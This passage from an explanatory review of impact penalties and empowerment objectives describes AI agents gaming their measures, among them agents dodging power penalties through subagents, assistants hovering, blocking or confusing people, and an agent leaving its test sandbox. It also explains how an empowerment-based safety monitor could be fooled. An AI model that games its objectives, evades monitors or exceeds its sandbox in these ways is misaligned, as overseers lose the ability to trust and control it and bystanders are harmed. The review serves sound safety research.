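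The stepwise baseline lets the first robot avoid the penalty more completely. An agent that does nothing receives no penalty, because its action matches the baseline, so the first robot only has to avoid a penalty while it is building the subagent. It attaches the subagent's legs last and programs the subagent to wait two turns. If the first robot heads for the red button in that time, the subagent does nothing to change the first robot's chances of reaching it. Otherwise the subagent can do whatever the first robot wanted, including pressing the red button, while the first robot stands still and receives no penalty.

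Penalties on lost ability are harder to escape. A robot that gives its only pair of legs to a subagent can no longer reach the red button itself. It can avoid the penalty by keeping command of the subagent, but then the two together keep the ability that the designer wanted to protect. Armstrong concludes that relative reachability mostly withstands his argument when the baseline is inaction from the start, but not when the baseline is stepwise. He thinks the argument is more damaging to AUP, because AUP was meant to stop agents from gaining power.

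Armstrong's argument is theoretical and doesn't show a learning agent discovering the trick by itself. He also acknowledges that thirty auxiliary goals would restrict the subagent more than one does. But an agent capable enough to be dangerous would be better than he was at finding such a design, and it would only need a smaller penalty than it would incur by acting itself. It may not need a second robot. In his example, the robot could make itself unable to turn while walking and then go straight past the red button, since it could no longer step onto it. *Appendix*, an earlier post on how subagents could become powerful, describes a subagent that promises to obey orders its builder never gives.

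### Repairs and replies

Turner agreed that the problem was serious. He said the main open challenge for penalties of this kind is that the formal measure of power can stop tracking the agent's actual power. People have proposed at least three repairs.

A designer could also count what the subagent is able to do. Armstrong objects that this would first require defining a subagent. The first robot could instead start a boulder rolling down the corridor, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose to turn south. A subagent with fixed programming isn't clearly different from the boulder.

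Another suggestion was to use rollouts, which means simulating the first robot doing nothing for many steps. If the subagent would go on to change the robot's abilities, a rollout should reveal this when the robot builds the subagent. Armstrong replied that this brings back the restrictions of the older inaction baseline without removing the loophole. Rollouts limit what the subagent can do, but it can still stand beside the red button.

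Turner's own fix, also from February 2020, uses the agent's main goal instead of the random ones. The penalty applies when the agent becomes better able to achieve that goal than it would be if it did nothing. A subagent that kept this penalty at zero would have to keep the agent from getting better at achieving its goal, so the agent would have no reason to build it. Turner also excluded the agent's immediate reward from the calculation, so that the agent would be penalized for gaining power and not for doing its job.

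One critic objected that an agent like this might either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on the size of the penalty. The critic wanted to see an agent that puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, rather than one that switches between taking over the world and leaving the strawberry where it is. The critic also noted that Turner had tried the method only in the off-switch gridworld, and that it can't prevent side effects even in principle. The last objection seems right. Breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the main goal doesn't change the agent's ability to achieve that goal, so the agent isn't penalised for it. The repair therefore loses the protection that the random goals provided.

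A commenter considered penalising anyone's success at the auxiliary goals, not just the agent's. That would cover a subagent the agent built, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop people from achieving those goals, because the penalty would apply to their success too.

### Later versions

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up to the work on relative reachability, proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do tasks it might receive later. This reward gives the agent no reason to interfere with events like the sushi being eaten, but the paper leaves worlds with chance events to later research.

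Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses these penalties as parts of other methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) includes one with the stepwise baseline in a model of altruistic behaviour, and penalises only harmful changes. In the 2019 gridworlds, changing AUP to penalise only losses made it fail the off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from auxiliary goals to other ways of scoring actions, and adjusts λ while the agent is running. That adjustment could help with the choice of λ, which determined whether the agent in the worked example accepted shutdown. The method would help with subagents only if the scores also reflected what other machines could do, which somebody would first have to define.

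*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, but the person it looks after may have different options to lose. The paper also requires every action to avoid harming that person, and lets the agent pursue rewards only among actions that meet this requirement. A larger reward therefore can't justify an exception, as it could with the off switch.

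## Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

An AI assistant can try to increase a person's options rather than its own. The approach is appealing because the assistant doesn't need to know what she is trying to do. Cannell proposes maximising humanity's empowerment, but the experiments so far use small games and grids. In some of them the assistant raised its score without helping the person, and in others it helped her at someone else's expense.

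### A game companion and the three laws of robotics

Many computer games give the player a companion, a character that the program controls and that fights on the player's side. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted a companion that would behave sensibly even in games whose rules and levels keep changing, where nobody can script its behaviour in advance. On each turn, their companion takes the action with the highest value of

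0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

Each term is averaged over how the player and the enemies might respond. Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor readings, and it keeps the companion close enough to be useful. The researchers call the combination of terms coupled empowerment, and they found the weights by trial and error.

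They tested the companion in a simple dungeon game, with a horizon of two moves. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion shot the enemy, and would have done so even if it was in no danger itself. It followed the player through a narrow corridor, where it had fewer moves than in an open room, and it mostly kept out of the player's way. When both were in danger and the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. These are descriptions of a few staged scenes, without statistics or human players.

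Two of the scenes went wrong at first. In most games, a badly wounded character can do everything a healthy one can, so the player's empowerment doesn't fall until death is within the horizon. The companion therefore ignored an enemy that needed several more shots to kill the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making injured characters' actions fail at random, so that a character with 3 of its 10 health points succeeds only 30% of the time. The companion also avoided the player, who could have shot it, so they made it disregard any action by the player that was likely to kill it. Both fixes add information about injuries and allies that the empowerment formula lacks.

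The transfer term also carries a risk, because it measures how much the companion can change what the player perceives, whether that helps or harms the player. Pointing a gun at the player counts as this kind of influence. With these weights, an action that reduces the player's empowerment by 1 bit and gives the companion 2 more bits of influence over the player changes the total by −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1, so the companion would take it. The formula allows this behaviour, although none of the scenes produced it.

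In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. According to *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), Salge and Polani's version reverses the transfer term so that it measures the person's influence on the robot. This is a better stand-in for obedience, since a robot that ignores all orders scores zero. But, as with the swapped door signs, a robot that reliably does the opposite of what it is told scores as well as an obedient one.

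### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

Du and colleagues called their own method Assistance via Empowerment, or AvE. It adds a bonus to whatever ordinary reward the assistant has:

R = R_ordinary + c × (person's estimated empowerment)

The ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the bonus.

In their first test, heavy blocks trap a simulated person in a small grid, and only the assistant can move the blocks. It doesn't know which cell she wants to reach. It estimates her empowerment as the block-world agent did, by counting the different end states of 1,000 random sequences of moves. The researchers compared this with goal inference, in which the assistant keeps a list of possible goals, updates their probabilities as she moves, and helps with the most likely ones. The table shows how often she reached her goal in 100 trials and the average number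 of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's real goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would have moved the block because it was in her way. But when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, goal inference was as reliable as maximising empowerment, and faster.

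Counting end states doesn't work when positions are continuous, so for their second test Du and colleagues had the assistant simulate a few random futures and measure the variance of the final positions, which takes little computation. They also tried this method in the grid, where it succeeded 99% or 100% of the time but took longer.

Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose a person can reach any of 21 evenly spaced points on a line from −10 to 10, all equally likely. The variance is about 37. If an assistant blocks every point except the two ends, the variance rises to 100, but the number of places she can reach falls from 21 to 2, and her empowerment falls from 4.4 bits to 1. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance. The researchers acknowledge that using variance in place of empowerment assumes the noise is the same everywhere.

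They tested the bonus in *Lunar Lander*, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad with three thrusters. A copilot can override the player's controls. It sees the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the pad. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They reported having more control too, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. This is good evidence that a modest bonus can help real people with a hard control task.

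The weight of the bonus, c, mattered a great deal. The researchers tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. When c was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which is the failure a commenter raised against Cannell's proposal. The player and the copilot steer the same craft, so the bonus depends on where the craft could go, whoever is steering. It is higher for a stable craft in mid-air, which can still go in many directions, than for a landed one, which can't go anywhere. The copilot could therefore game the bonus by hovering, which keeps the score high but takes away the player's ability to land.

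The researchers avoided the problem by choosing the weight that led to the most successful landings. They could do that only because they knew the player wanted to land. A designer who doesn't know what people want can't measure success, so can't choose the weight this way.

### Helpers that maximise another agent's choice

AvE needs a simulator to work out what the person could do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for measures that a helper could learn by watching. They call the agent it helps the leader, and they define three measures of her choice:

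- Discrete choice is the number of states she might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of her state after n steps. The helper's own actions are held fixed in the calculation, so it can't raise the score just by varying its own behaviour.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of her next action.

The second measure, entropic choice, equals her effective empowerment if the world is deterministic. If it isn't, entropic choice also counts noise as choice, as in the earlier coin example.

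In most of their tests, they trained the leader to do a task, then froze her policy and trained the helper to maximise how much choice she had. They judged the helper by how well the leader did the task. In a foraging game, the two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from her pursuers. The pursuers caught her less often than when the helpers were trained on her own reward, perhaps because the amount of choice she has changes at every step, whereas the reward penalises the helpers only after a pursuer catches her.

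Another test involved no movement. A helper handed out three types of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the types. When the helper acted at random, 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. Maximising the consumers' choice reduced this to between 7% and 8%, about the same as training on their actual preferences. The helper could do well only by giving each consumer something useful, so these gains were real.

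The clearest failure occurred in a grid where the leader's apple was at the closed end of a corridor. She could reach it without help, but going in would lower her measured choice because an agent in a corridor has few moves. When the helper used a short horizon and gave enough weight to later steps, it stood in the entrance. This kept her measured choice from falling but prevented her from getting the apple.

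A longer horizon prevented this if the helper also gave enough weight to the future. With those settings, the helper also opened a door that the leader couldn't open herself. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE on the same two grids with horizons from 1 to 12. The AvE assistant opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked for both. They suspect that AvE's score mixes the assistant's influence with the leader's. As with the lander, someone had to know what the leader wanted in order to tell which settings were good.

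### Rewarding the difference a person's action makes

AvE's random simulations also become less informative as the world gets more complicated. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced them with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. Their assistant maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ) ]

Aₜ is the person's action at step t, S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and γ is the discount factor.

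The method trains networks to make two predictions of the future. Both use the current state and the assistant's action, but only one also uses the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference:

r = log p(s⁺ | s, assistant's action, person's action) − log p(s⁺ | s, assistant's action)

If the person's action makes the future that follows twice as probable, the reward is 1 bit. If she presses a button that does nothing, the two predictions agree and the reward is zero. The networks learn by telling real futures from shuffled ones, but subtracting the second prediction removes the false credit that Belikov warned a trapped agent could get.

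Myers and colleagues call the method Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. They first tried it in the grid with heavy blocks. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tried it in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, with a program trained to imitate human players as the other cook. The table gives average rewards.

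| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most useful comparison, because neither of the older methods clearly beat it in any kitchen. ESR beat it by 21%, 40% and 32%, which is impressive because the ESR assistant had no information about recipes or scores. However, the paper includes no tests with real people.

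In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the other cook put an onion in an empty pot and then add another. Filling a different pot that was already nearly full might have produced a meal sooner, but following the other cook made that cook's choice of pot matter more. An assistant with this reward has a reason to hold back from useful work that doesn't depend on what the person does.

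Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. It assumes that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states, and that every state is reachable. If the horizon is long enough,

average reward ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.72 and β measures how consistently she picks the better action. The theorem sets a minimum for her average reward over all the goals she might have. Raising effective empowerment raises that minimum, but she could still do worse at the goal she actually has. The researchers give the example of a family that has fewer places to go on holiday after having a child. They don't want an assistant to get in the way of the decision to have a child. They also warn that an assistant able to limit its own observations might exploit its reward.

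### A person who can't decide

Effective empowerment has another weakness, which follows from a basic property of mutual information:

I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ H(A | s)

A person's actions can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about which action she will take. Suppose she has a choice of two doors and takes the left one 99% of the time because it leads home. Her effective empowerment is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

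The assistant could cover the signs, making her so unsure that she picks each door half the time. This would raise the value to 1 bit. The doors would still lead to the same places, but she would get home half the time instead of 99% of the time.

If the assistant instead opens a third door, and she still goes left 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two doors, her effective empowerment rises by only 0.01 bits. Confusing her adds 0.92 bits, about 90 times as much. Ordinary empowerment doesn't reward confusing her, because it stays at 1 bit.

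Immediate choice is even easier to game in this way, because it assigns one bit to a person who is equally likely to press either of two buttons that do nothing.

This kind of gaming requires an assistant that can change how a person makes decisions, so studies that fix the person's policy exclude it. Franzmeyer and colleagues froze the leader's policy in their main tests, and the cook in *Overcooked* was an imitation model trained beforehand. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran one extra test in which they trained the leader and the helper together, with the same results, but the leader was learning from her own reward and the helper could do little except work a door or stand in the way. These results don't show what an assistant would do if it could talk to a person, hide information from her or change what she wants. This problem is more pressing for assistants that work through text.

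Even when a person's policy is held fixed, an assistant can still steer her towards situations where she is already undecided. The helper at the corridor similarly kept the leader out of the place where she had the fewest moves, though it couldn't make her want the apple less.

### When someone else is in the room

In homes and hospitals, an assistant works around people it isn't serving. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied what happens to these bystanders in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which they have since revised and retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a user, a bystander and an assistant in a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, and both can stand on the same goal square at once, so the rules don't force them to compete. Neither can move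 the boxes or walk through the other.

The assistant maximises the user's empowerment three steps ahead. To estimate it, the program tries each of her possible next moves, simulates everyone moving at random afterwards, and records where she ends up. The estimate is the mutual information between her next move and her final position. The calculation makes all her next moves equally likely, so the assistant can't raise the estimate by making her undecided.

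An assistant disempowers the bystander if he has less empowerment over a whole episode than he would have had with a reference assistant. In symbols, it does so if

E_ref[ Σ γᵗ E_B(sₜ) ] − E_assistant[ Σ γᵗ E_B(sₜ) ] > 0

E_B(sₜ) is the bystander's empowerment at step t. The reference could be, for example, an assistant that acts at random.

Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes these actions often enough, and its other differences in behaviour don't make up for the bystander's loss, it disempowers him. For example, suppose it takes two more such actions than the reference assistant, and each lowers his empowerment by at least half a bit. He ends up less empowered unless he gains at least 1 bit in other ways. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses. Experiments are needed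 to find out how often such actions are available and whether an assistant will learn to take them.

The first version of the paper used four hand-made grids and four objectives: empowerment, AvE's variance, discrete choice and entropic choice. Every objective led the assistant to disempower the bystander in every grid. The revised version uses 400 computer-generated layouts and compares empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant tries to get the user to her goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in each of four settings.

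| Setting | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% |
| 2 | 56% | 61% |
| 3 | 31% | 58% |
| 4, with freezing | 27% | 96% |

The settings differ in what the assistant can do. In some, it has a body and can only push or pull boxes next to it, while in others it can move any box from anywhere. In the last setting, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

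The gap in that setting is probably large because the assistants look different distances ahead. A bystander on the other side of the grid can't affect where the user could be in three steps, so freezing him adds little to her empowerment. An assistant trying to get her to a distant goal has to consider her whole route, so freezing anyone who might later get in her way can help. Doing so doesn't lower the assistant's reward, because the reward doesn't take the bystander into account.

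These rates depend on how the program generates the layouts. It starts the user where boxes can trap her and keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path to his goal, so she has a lot to gain and he has a lot to lose. The problem is common in grids like these, but we can't infer from these rates how common it would be in a hospital.

### How the bystander loses options

The most direct way an assistant can disempower a bystander is by blocking him. In one of the hand-made grids, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which traps the bystander. It could pull the box back out afterwards, but it has no reason to. Constriction is a milder version, in which the bystander can still move but has less space. An assistant can also disempower him by omission, when it leaves an obstacle in place that the reference assistant would have moved. Omission counts because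 the definition compares the trained assistant with the reference assistant, whether or not the trained one did anything to him.

Freezing a bystander can raise the user's empowerment because other people make the results of her actions less certain. Suppose she can go through a doorway or stay where she is, and half the time the bystander steps into the doorway first and blocks her. If she is equally likely to choose either move, her action carries about 0.31 bits of information about where she ends up. If the assistant freezes him somewhere else, it carries 1 bit. In the hand-made grid where freezing was possible, the assistant froze the bystander increasingly often as training went on, although nobody had told it to interfere with him.

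This is a transfer of control, like taking the only key to a shared building. It isn't gaming, at least if the measure is meant to represent only the user. In the examples of gaming, the user gains nothing. The pilot of the hovering craft can't land, the leader can't get to her apple, and the confused woman often fails to get home.

The box in the hallway fits neither description perfectly. The user really is free, so the measure of her options is accurate. But pushing the box took away the bystander's way out without benefiting anyone, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside.

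A better measure of the user's options could stop an assistant from gaming it, but even a perfect measure would let the assistant freeze other people for her benefit. Assistants that inferred and pursued the user's actual goal harmed bystanders more often than those that maximised her empowerment, so empowerment is not the main cause of the harm. Any objective that leaves out bystanders gives the assistant no reason to protect them.

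### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious fix is to maximise the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 versions of one hand-made grid, which differed only in the positions of the goals and the key that each person has to collect first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 versions, and the goal was in the hallway in the other four.

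That is 96%, far more than the 27% to 56% in the generated layouts. The assistant doesn't see the goals, so moving them has a limited effect on what it learns. The 110 versions are therefore closer to one test repeated many times than to 110 independent tests.

In the 106 affected versions, the joint objective worked better than the researchers had expected. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than she did with an assistant that served only her. In one example that the researchers plot, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

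Yang and colleagues are unsure whether the bystander's loss of empowerment is a failure. Someone who buys an assistant may expect it to put her first, but the people around her may reasonably expect it not to trap them. Simply adding up their empowerment doesn't settle the matter, because the assistant can still take 1 bit from the bystander whenever that gives the user more than 1 bit. Combining people's options fairly takes a different formula. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult in a busy hospital corridor.

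## Language-model agents: measuring their empowerment and training them to empower users

An agent built on a language model reads text and acts by writing it. For example, it writes a command to click a link, or helps a programmer by suggesting the next lines of code. Effective empowerment is the information that actions carry about later states, given how the actor actually behaves. Researchers have recently used it to estimate how much influence language-model agents have, and to train a coding assistant that leaves the important choices to its user. In both cases the later state is text, which may include whatever the agent or the user has just written.

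### Estimating influence from transcripts

EELMA, a method for estimating the empowerment of language-model agents, was originally motivated by safety. The 2025 project page *EELMA*, from the research training programme MATS, notes a growing concern that agents will seek power and a lack of empirical methods for measuring how much power they have. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; revised May 2026) describes the finished method, which uses recordings of what an agent saw and did but not the agent's goals or task scores.

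Two sentences can describe the same situation in different words, so counting distinct texts would badly overstate the number of states. EELMA therefore uses an encoder to turn each text into 32 numbers, and trains it to give similar numbers to descriptions of situations that lead to similar futures.

As in the method that Myers and colleagues used for their *Overcooked* assistant, two models then learn to tell real futures from false ones. The first sees only the agent's situation, and the second also sees its action. Each gives a matching score f to 256 later texts, of which one really did follow and the rest come from other runs. Training raises the average of

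log₂ [ e^f(real text) / mean of e^f over all 256 texts ]

This is a lower bound on the information that the model's input carries about the future, and it can't exceed log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Even if a model puts all its weight on the real text, that weight is only 256 times the mean. The estimate of effective empowerment is then the average gain from seeing the action:

estimate = average of [ f(situation, action, real text) − f(situation, real text) ]

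Subtracting one model's score from the other's no longer guarantees a lower bound, so the result can be too high or too low.

The ceiling can also hide real control. If every run takes place on a different website, the first model can pick out the right later page by recognising the site, which already gives it the maximum score of 8 bits. The second model also receives the action as input, but it can't score any higher, even if the agent's choice of link decided which page it reached. EELMA's published estimates are mostly below 1 bit, but this doesn't rule the problem out, because each estimate is the difference between two scores that could both be large.

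### Games, websites and customer service

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in text versions of a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. These games are small enough that empowerment can be calculated directly. EELMA's estimates ranked the states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 is a perfect match). An agent shut in by boxes scored close to zero, and an agent that could push the boxes scored higher than one that couldn't.

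They then had another language model paraphrase the observations. In the grid, EELMA's average estimate rose only slightly, from 0.149 to 0.155 bits, while the direct calculation fell from 0.134 to 0.011 because it treated every new wording as a new state. In the Tower of Hanoi, however, EELMA's estimate fell from 0.223 to 0.025. The encoder can handle some variation in wording, but it can still lose most of the signal when a description has to specify several disks and rods.

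WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, is closer to real use. The table gives each agent's success rate and estimated empowerment in bits.

| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 | 14.4%, 0.51 | 12.2%, 0.38 |
| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 | 14.2%, 0.71 | 17.1%, 0.39 |
| Shopping | 15.5%, 0.50 | 12.8%, 0.69 | 15.0%, 0.55 |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 | 14.8%, 0.46 | 17.0%, 0.36 |

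GPT-4o had the highest empowerment on every site but the highest success rate only on GitLab. Song and colleagues compare empowerment with a discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps. GPT-4o has the highest discounted reward on three of the four sites, so the empowerment estimate seems to reflect how directly an agent reaches its goal more than how often it succeeds.

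Across all 16 combinations of website and agent, including a fourth agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was 0.39. Five simpler measures, such as the variety of an agent's actions (0.09), had lower correlations, but with only 16 points, a correlation of 0.39 could easily arise by chance. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests using software tools, the correlation was 0.71 across only six points. The paper's abstract calls the relationship with task performance strong, which is fair for the games but overstates the results of these two tests.

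Some scores were inflated even though nobody had trained the agents to raise them. In 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, the Qwen agent left the test site, most often for the real Reddit. In the retail part of τ-bench, small models made many different invalid tool calls while completing hardly any tasks. The inflated scores are errors if the measure is meant to track ability, but a safety monitor probably should react when an agent leaves its sandbox.

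### Typing the right password

According to the lay summary of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, the method highlights moments when an agent gains unexpected access, without anyone specifying what to look for. The main evidence comes from a version of the shop administration site with automatic login switched off, where the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The table shows the average empowerment estimate, in bits, for each kind of entry.

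| Entry | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 | 0.170 |
| Password | 0.210 | −0.152 |

Valid passwords scored well above invalid ones, as expected if the estimate detects new access. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, because there were only 22 invalid usernames.

The value for invalid passwords is negative, but the information an action carries about the future can't be negative on average, so the value is wrong by at least 0.152 bits, nearly three quarters of the average for valid passwords. Song and colleagues attribute negative values to limited samples and approximation. A valid username also scores twice as high as a valid password, which is strange because a username gives no access by itself. One possible reason is that a username stays visible on the page after the agent types it, while a password field usually hides its contents.

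Logging in was also part of the task, since WebArena's standard instructions tell agents where to find the passwords. This test therefore doesn't show what the estimate would be for an agent that gained unauthorized access.

### The agent's own words in the record

If the recorded state includes what the agent wrote, the empowerment estimate can rise even when the agent has no effect on the world. WebArena gives the agent the page's text and address, the objective and the agent's previous action. Song and colleagues don't specify which of these fields the encoder receives, and they don't report a test with the previous action removed.

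Suppose an agent types one of eight words, chosen at random, into a page that ignores all input. The agent has no influence over the website. But if the next recorded state lists the previous action, that state reveals which word the agent typed, and the measured one-step empowerment is 3 bits. Salge and colleagues' example of an agent that senses its own actions has the same fault. Looking further ahead would reduce this error, because each state lists only the latest action.

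We can't tell from the games whether this happened, because their observations include the positions of objects but not the last move. A simple check would be to run EELMA on WebArena with and without the field. Even without the field, words typed into a search box stay on the page, and a customer-service agent's messages become part of the conversation, so a designer would still need to separate the agent's text from its effects.

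The objective field could distort the estimate in the other direction. It stays the same throughout a run, so if the encoder receives it, a model can find the right later text just by matching objectives. That would push both models towards the 8-bit ceiling and hide the effect of the action.

### Reliable agents score lower

Effective empowerment is low for predictable agents, such as the woman who nearly always took the left door, which is another weakness in a safety measure. If an agent takes an action with probability p, the action's value is at most log₂(1/p) bits. In the login test, the agent typed 244 valid passwords and 265 invalid ones, so p was about 0.48 on average and the limit for a valid entry was about 1.06 bits. For an agent that got the password right 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.014 bits.

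A monitor based on this quantity would therefore react to an agent that sometimes manages to log in, but hardly at all to one that always does. Penalising high scores would make this worse, because an agent could lower its score without giving up any access, by always using that access in the same way.

Song and colleagues suggest, as future work, training agents on EELMA's estimates. An agent rewarded for high scores could raise them by varying its wording or filling in fields that nothing depends on. The correlations Song and colleagues report come from agents that had no reason to change the score, so they provide little evidence about agents that do.

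### Completing only the predictable code

Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption. Users who accept the block then spend time repairing it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the user has a decision to make. The method, called Empower, applies the idea behind the earlier game-playing assistants to real programming tools.

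The training data are finished programs. For each one, the method picks a random point and asks a language model how likely the following text is, given only what comes before. It keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ π(continuation | program so far) < η

Here π is the language model's probability and η is a threshold in bits. The assistant is then trained to write that continuation and stop. Nobody has to rate its suggestions, because the training target is what the programmer wrote.

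Suppose the next four tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.81, and all four have a probability of 0.24. In the simulated tests η was 0.32, which requires a probability above 0.80, so the training example would end after the third token.

Ellis and colleagues connect this rule to effective empowerment as follows. Let X be what the user types next and T the later text. Given the program so far,

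I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T) ≤ H(X)

If the next token is easy to predict, H(X) is small, so typing it gives the user little influence and the assistant may as well type it for her. The method can't calculate H(X) exactly, so it uses the surprise of the token she actually typed, −log₂ π(X). The paper acknowledges that this is a rough approximation.

In their set-up, the later text T is the program. Whatever she types, X, is still there at the next step, so T determines X and H(X | T) is zero. The measure then equals H(X), the unpredictability of her typing. A choice among eight equally likely variable names scores 3 bits, the same as a choice among eight equally likely algorithms. This is the same problem as with the differently coloured trains, but it does little harm here because the assistant just stops and lets her type the name.

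Because the threshold limits the total surprise of the continuation, it can also cut off text that contains no real decision. At η = 0.32, a passage where every token is 99% certain still ends after 22 tokens. A higher threshold can let real decisions through. At η = 4, the setting Ellis and colleagues used with real people, a continuation could include an even choice among eight alternatives, which carries 3 bits of surprise, and the assistant would learn to make that choice for the user.

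### Simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues first used a language model as the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds per problem, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how many of 554 competition problems it solved with each assistant. "Best alternative" is the best result from the same assistant model when it was either untrained or trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

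| Assistant model | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama 70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six comparisons, though its lead with Qwen3 8B and the Llama programmer was about the size of the statistical error. It also led on a score that gives less credit for a correct solution the more text the programmer had to read and write.

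The results don't include a programmer working without an assistant, so we can't tell whether Empower helped or only hindered less than the other assistants did. The simulated programmer also couldn't change code it had already written, so any bad suggestion it accepted was permanent. This favours an assistant that makes short, safe suggestions.

Eighteen people, who could delete code as they worked, took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with Empower. The other was not, and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

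| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more. If people had no preference, a result at least that favourable would happen about 1.5% of the time. Seventeen said they had to delete less of its work, and 11 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

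This is good evidence that people found the assistant less annoying, but weaker evidence that they gained control over their programs, because Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more problems or finished sooner. Because the threshold made suggestions fewer and shorter, the study also can't rule out that an assistant making equally few and equally short suggestions for some other reason would have been just as popular.

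### What the threshold would reward under pressure

Empower gives the assistant few chances to game the measure, because the rule selects passages from finished programs before training starts. The assistant then learns to imitate those passages, and nothing it writes can change their scores. This protection would disappear if a designer turned the rule into a reward, for example by giving the assistant a point for every token it adds while staying below the threshold.

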